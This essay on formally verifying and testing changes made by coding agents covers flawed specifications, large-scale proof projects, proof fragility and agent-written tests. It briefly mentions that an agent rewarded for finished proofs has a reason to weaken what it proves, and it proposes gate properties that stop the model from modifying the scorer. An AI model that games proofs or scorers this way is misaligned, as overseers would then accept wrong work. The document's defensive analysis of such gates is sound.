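The agent's function removes duplicates before sorting, so it turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The function's output is always in order, so the proof is valid and the kernel accepts it. The kernel would also accept such a proof for a function that always returned an empty list.

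The property leaves out the requirement that sorting must keep every item. To add it, the specification has to state that each value $v$ occurs as often in the output $y$ as in the input $x$:

$$\text{count}(v, y) = \text{count}(v, x) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

If the output must be a rearrangement of the input, ordered from smallest to largest, each list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output, so any function that meets both conditions sorts correctly. These conditions don't limit running time, so the function could still be too slow to use.

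One ordinary test that expects [1, 3, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3] would have caught the mistake, so tests remain useful for checking the specification itself. Before relying on a property, a tester can try it on outputs already known to be right or wrong.

### Errors that a valid proof can hide

A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a tool had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The tool declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

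Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, also cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. In that study, 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. An agent that gains from finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement, so the gate should be set up so that the agent can't choose what it has to prove.

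Even a good property may be proved about the wrong program. If a model reads the code and writes its own description of it in Lean, the proof covers only that description. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a data store, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. A translator that follows fixed rules is safer, and differential fuzzing can compare the description with the original program.

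A proof also leaves out the software underneath the program. The compression library lean-zip has a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under 1 gigabyte. According to the blog kirancodes.me, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing executions against the library. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code but did find two bugs outside the scope of the proofs, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need. The theorem does not by itself show that the library compresses anything, because it would also hold if the compression and decompression functions returned their input unchanged.

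Kernel bugs are rarer but do occur. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of Lean's kernel exist in several programming languages and are unlikely to share a bug. A gate can therefore check a proof with more than one of them.

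### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzzing drivers because they were part of Google's OSS-Fuzz. The team turned what these drivers test into formal properties, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

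EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a meaningful share of them.

The guarantee assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, compiled for the RISC-V processor design and running on a model of Linux. It does not cover faults that involve several threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. Like a fuzzer that looks only for crashes, it also does not check whether the program's output is correct, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it.

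The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The kernel checks them, so nobody has to read them, but people still need to review the properties and the model of the machine.

While working on the proofs, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes another bug, in an image decoder, that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Where Claude had to patch a program first, the proof applies to the patched version, not the one already in use. Claude could not prove the property for some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these.

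Anthropic contrasts the project with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification took about 20 person-years. The new work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on Anthropic's page had worked on it full time for a month, the total would be about 1.25 person-years, not counting computing costs or earlier work on the tools.

seL4's proof is the stronger of the two results. It shows that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what a detailed specification requires, and experts spent years on that specification. Anthropic's team proved mainly that programs do not crash, and could derive the properties to prove from existing drivers. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is closer to what seL4's proof achieves.

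Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. The article also quotes June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, warning that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security.

### Keeping a proof valid after a change

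A self-modifying agent needs its proofs to hold for each new version, and even a harmless edit can break a proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested this with VERINA, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. They rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by moving code into a helper function, and used Lean to confirm that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Then they checked the old proofs against the new code.

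Every proof survived the most trivial kind of rewrite. Under the other kinds, the benchmark's human-written proofs survived 11.5% of the time on average, while proofs by three specialised models survived 32% to 44% of the time. The models' proofs also survived more often on tasks that had both a human and a model proof, but there were at most 25 such tasks, all short.

Of the 139 broken proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to repair, 109 needed only the name of the new helper function added to one line. In an acceptance gate, a broken proof for correct code causes a false rejection. An agent can safely make the repair itself as long as it cannot change the theorem.

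The three models were small and proved only 14–16% of the tasks within five attempts, so the results are weak evidence of what Claude could do in Anthropic's project. A proof can also break when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a program that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier but that a newer version of the proof tool could no longer verify. Updating the proof would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to a coding agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools.

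### Proofs about a self-modifying agent

Nobody can predict what a language model will write, but a proof about software that contains one can cover every text the model might produce. For example, a proof might show that no reply from the model can make a harness's file editor write outside the project folder. This is a statement about ordinary code, so proving it requires no theory of the model.

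| Property | What the proof would show | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory safety | No input makes the harness read or write memory outside its own data | Wrong output |
| Interface kept | The new editor accepts every call that the old one accepted and returns a result of the same form | Whether the model uses the new editor well |
| Scorer unmodified | No reply from the model makes the harness's file tools change the scorer's files | Changes made through a command shell, unless the operating system blocks them |

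For agents written in Python, memory safety depends mostly on the interpreter. Proving other properties requires a precise account of how Python behaves. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of the language, proved to follow a formal description of Python. It agreed with the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs and disagreed on about 850, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

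Formal methods can also find bugs in a harness without proving it correct. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's toolkit for building agents into Lean. The work took a couple of short prompts and led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. But because Claude had written the translation, any proof about it did not automatically apply to the real toolkit.

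A fair comparison between two harnesses also requires a guarantee that the model has stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. The system needs about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary generation, so it is better suited to spot checks than to whole benchmark runs. It also proves only where the text came from, so the proof is still valid if the model invents a test result.

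No comparable proof exists that a new prompt or tool makes an agent better at open-ended tasks. Such a proof would have to show that $\Delta J$, the expected gain over the tasks the agent will meet, is positive. That would require a formal description of those tasks, a definition of success on each, and a way to derive the model's response to the new prompt or tool. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs axioms of this kind, and nobody has them for a coding agent.

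If the model's replies involve no randomness, the claim that a new version solves more of 500 fixed tasks than the old one is a precise mathematical statement. The practical way to prove it is to run both versions on all 500 tasks, and the result guarantees nothing about how they will do on any other task. A gate can therefore use proofs to protect the harness and the scorer, but it has to estimate improvement from samples.

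People can review a property such as "the scorer stays unmodified" once and apply it to thousands of later changes. Each property that describes a new feature needs its own review, so proofs save less human work for new features.

### Tests that agents write while they work

Coding agents often write tests of their own while they repair a program. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by six models. All the models used the same simple harness, which let them decide whether to write tests:

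| Model | Tasks for which it wrote test files | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |

These models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show what the tests contributed. For a better comparison, Chen and colleagues changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing test files. This changed whether the agent wrote any test files on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For three of the models, the number of calls or tokens changed substantially.

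The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If two attempts at a task disagree 12.3% of the time, as in the Qwen Code study, the difference between two runs of 500 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.123 \times 500} \approx 7.8$ tasks. A true difference would have to be about 22 tasks, or 4.4 percentage points, to be detected 80% of the time.

The test files also served mainly for debugging. They contained many more print statements than assertions, and printing a value cannot cause a change to be rejected. An agent told not to write test files can still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code. The study therefore gives little reason to write more test files during a repair, but it does not measure how well an independent suite would work as an acceptance gate.

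Many model-written tests are wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counts a test script as correct if it reproduces the reported bug, passes after the developers' fix, and leaves the regression tests passing. A model asked for tests without further guidance met this standard 13% of the time. REAgent, which gives the model more guidance and several rounds of revision, averaged between 23% and 46%. Even these imperfect tests helped agents solve more tasks. An agent can ignore a misleading test while it works, but a gate that requires every test to pass would reject correct changes that fail it.

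### Tests aimed at planted faults

Tests written to expose particular faults have a better record, as in the SWE-ABS study. A model writes each test so that it passes on the original program and fails on a mutant.

If the original code is wrong, this method can produce a test that rejects correct code. Suppose the shop's bulk price should apply to orders of 100 items or more, but the agent's pricing function applies it only to orders of more than 100. A tool creates a mutant by changing "more than 100" to "100 or more", which happens to fix the bug. The model then writes a test that requires 100 items to cost 1,000, the price without the bulk discount, so the agent's version passes and the correct version fails.

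The mutant still shows which input matters most. Before saving the test, the tool could prompt for the result the specification requires for exactly 100 items. That result has to come from a source other than the agent's code.

### Shared blind spots

When one model writes both a change and its tests, the same error can appear in both. For example, an agent that incorrectly starts the bulk price at 101 items will write a faulty function and a test that the function passes.

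Let $b$ be the share of wrong changes that come from a misunderstanding the test writer shares, and suppose the tests miss all of these. If they miss a share $m_0$ of the other wrong changes, the overall miss rate is

$$m = b + (1-b)\,m_0.$$

With $b = 20\%$ and $m_0 = 12.5\%$, the gate accepts 30% of wrong changes. More tests from the same writer can reduce $m_0$, but the gate would accept 20% of wrong changes even if $m_0$ reached zero. The same limit applies to proofs if the agent writes the specification as well as the code.

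Information from outside the code can make a large difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects. It tried several methods, once with only the source code and once with the rule that the code violated:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
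| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

Models like this one may have memorised some of the older bugs in training, but that could help in both conditions. The rule also shows the model where to look, so a general specification would probably bring a smaller gain. Still, the same model with the same methods did far better when it did not have to work out the intended behaviour from faulty code.

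A test writer should work from the specification without seeing the agent's change, preferably before the agent makes it. Using a different model to write the tests may also help, but models trained on similar data can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Expected values are more independent when they come from a published standard, an older version of the software or a separately written program. The agent that Maaz and colleagues used for property-based testing was also somewhat independent, because other people had written the packages it tested.

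Developers can measure how independent two test suites are by running both on changes they already know to be wrong. If each suite misses 60 of 200 such changes and 45 of those misses are shared, adding the second suite stops only 15 more wrong changes. The sample has to include changes based on misunderstandings of the specification as well as small planted faults, because two suites can be nearly independent on typing mistakes and still encode the same misreading of a requirement.
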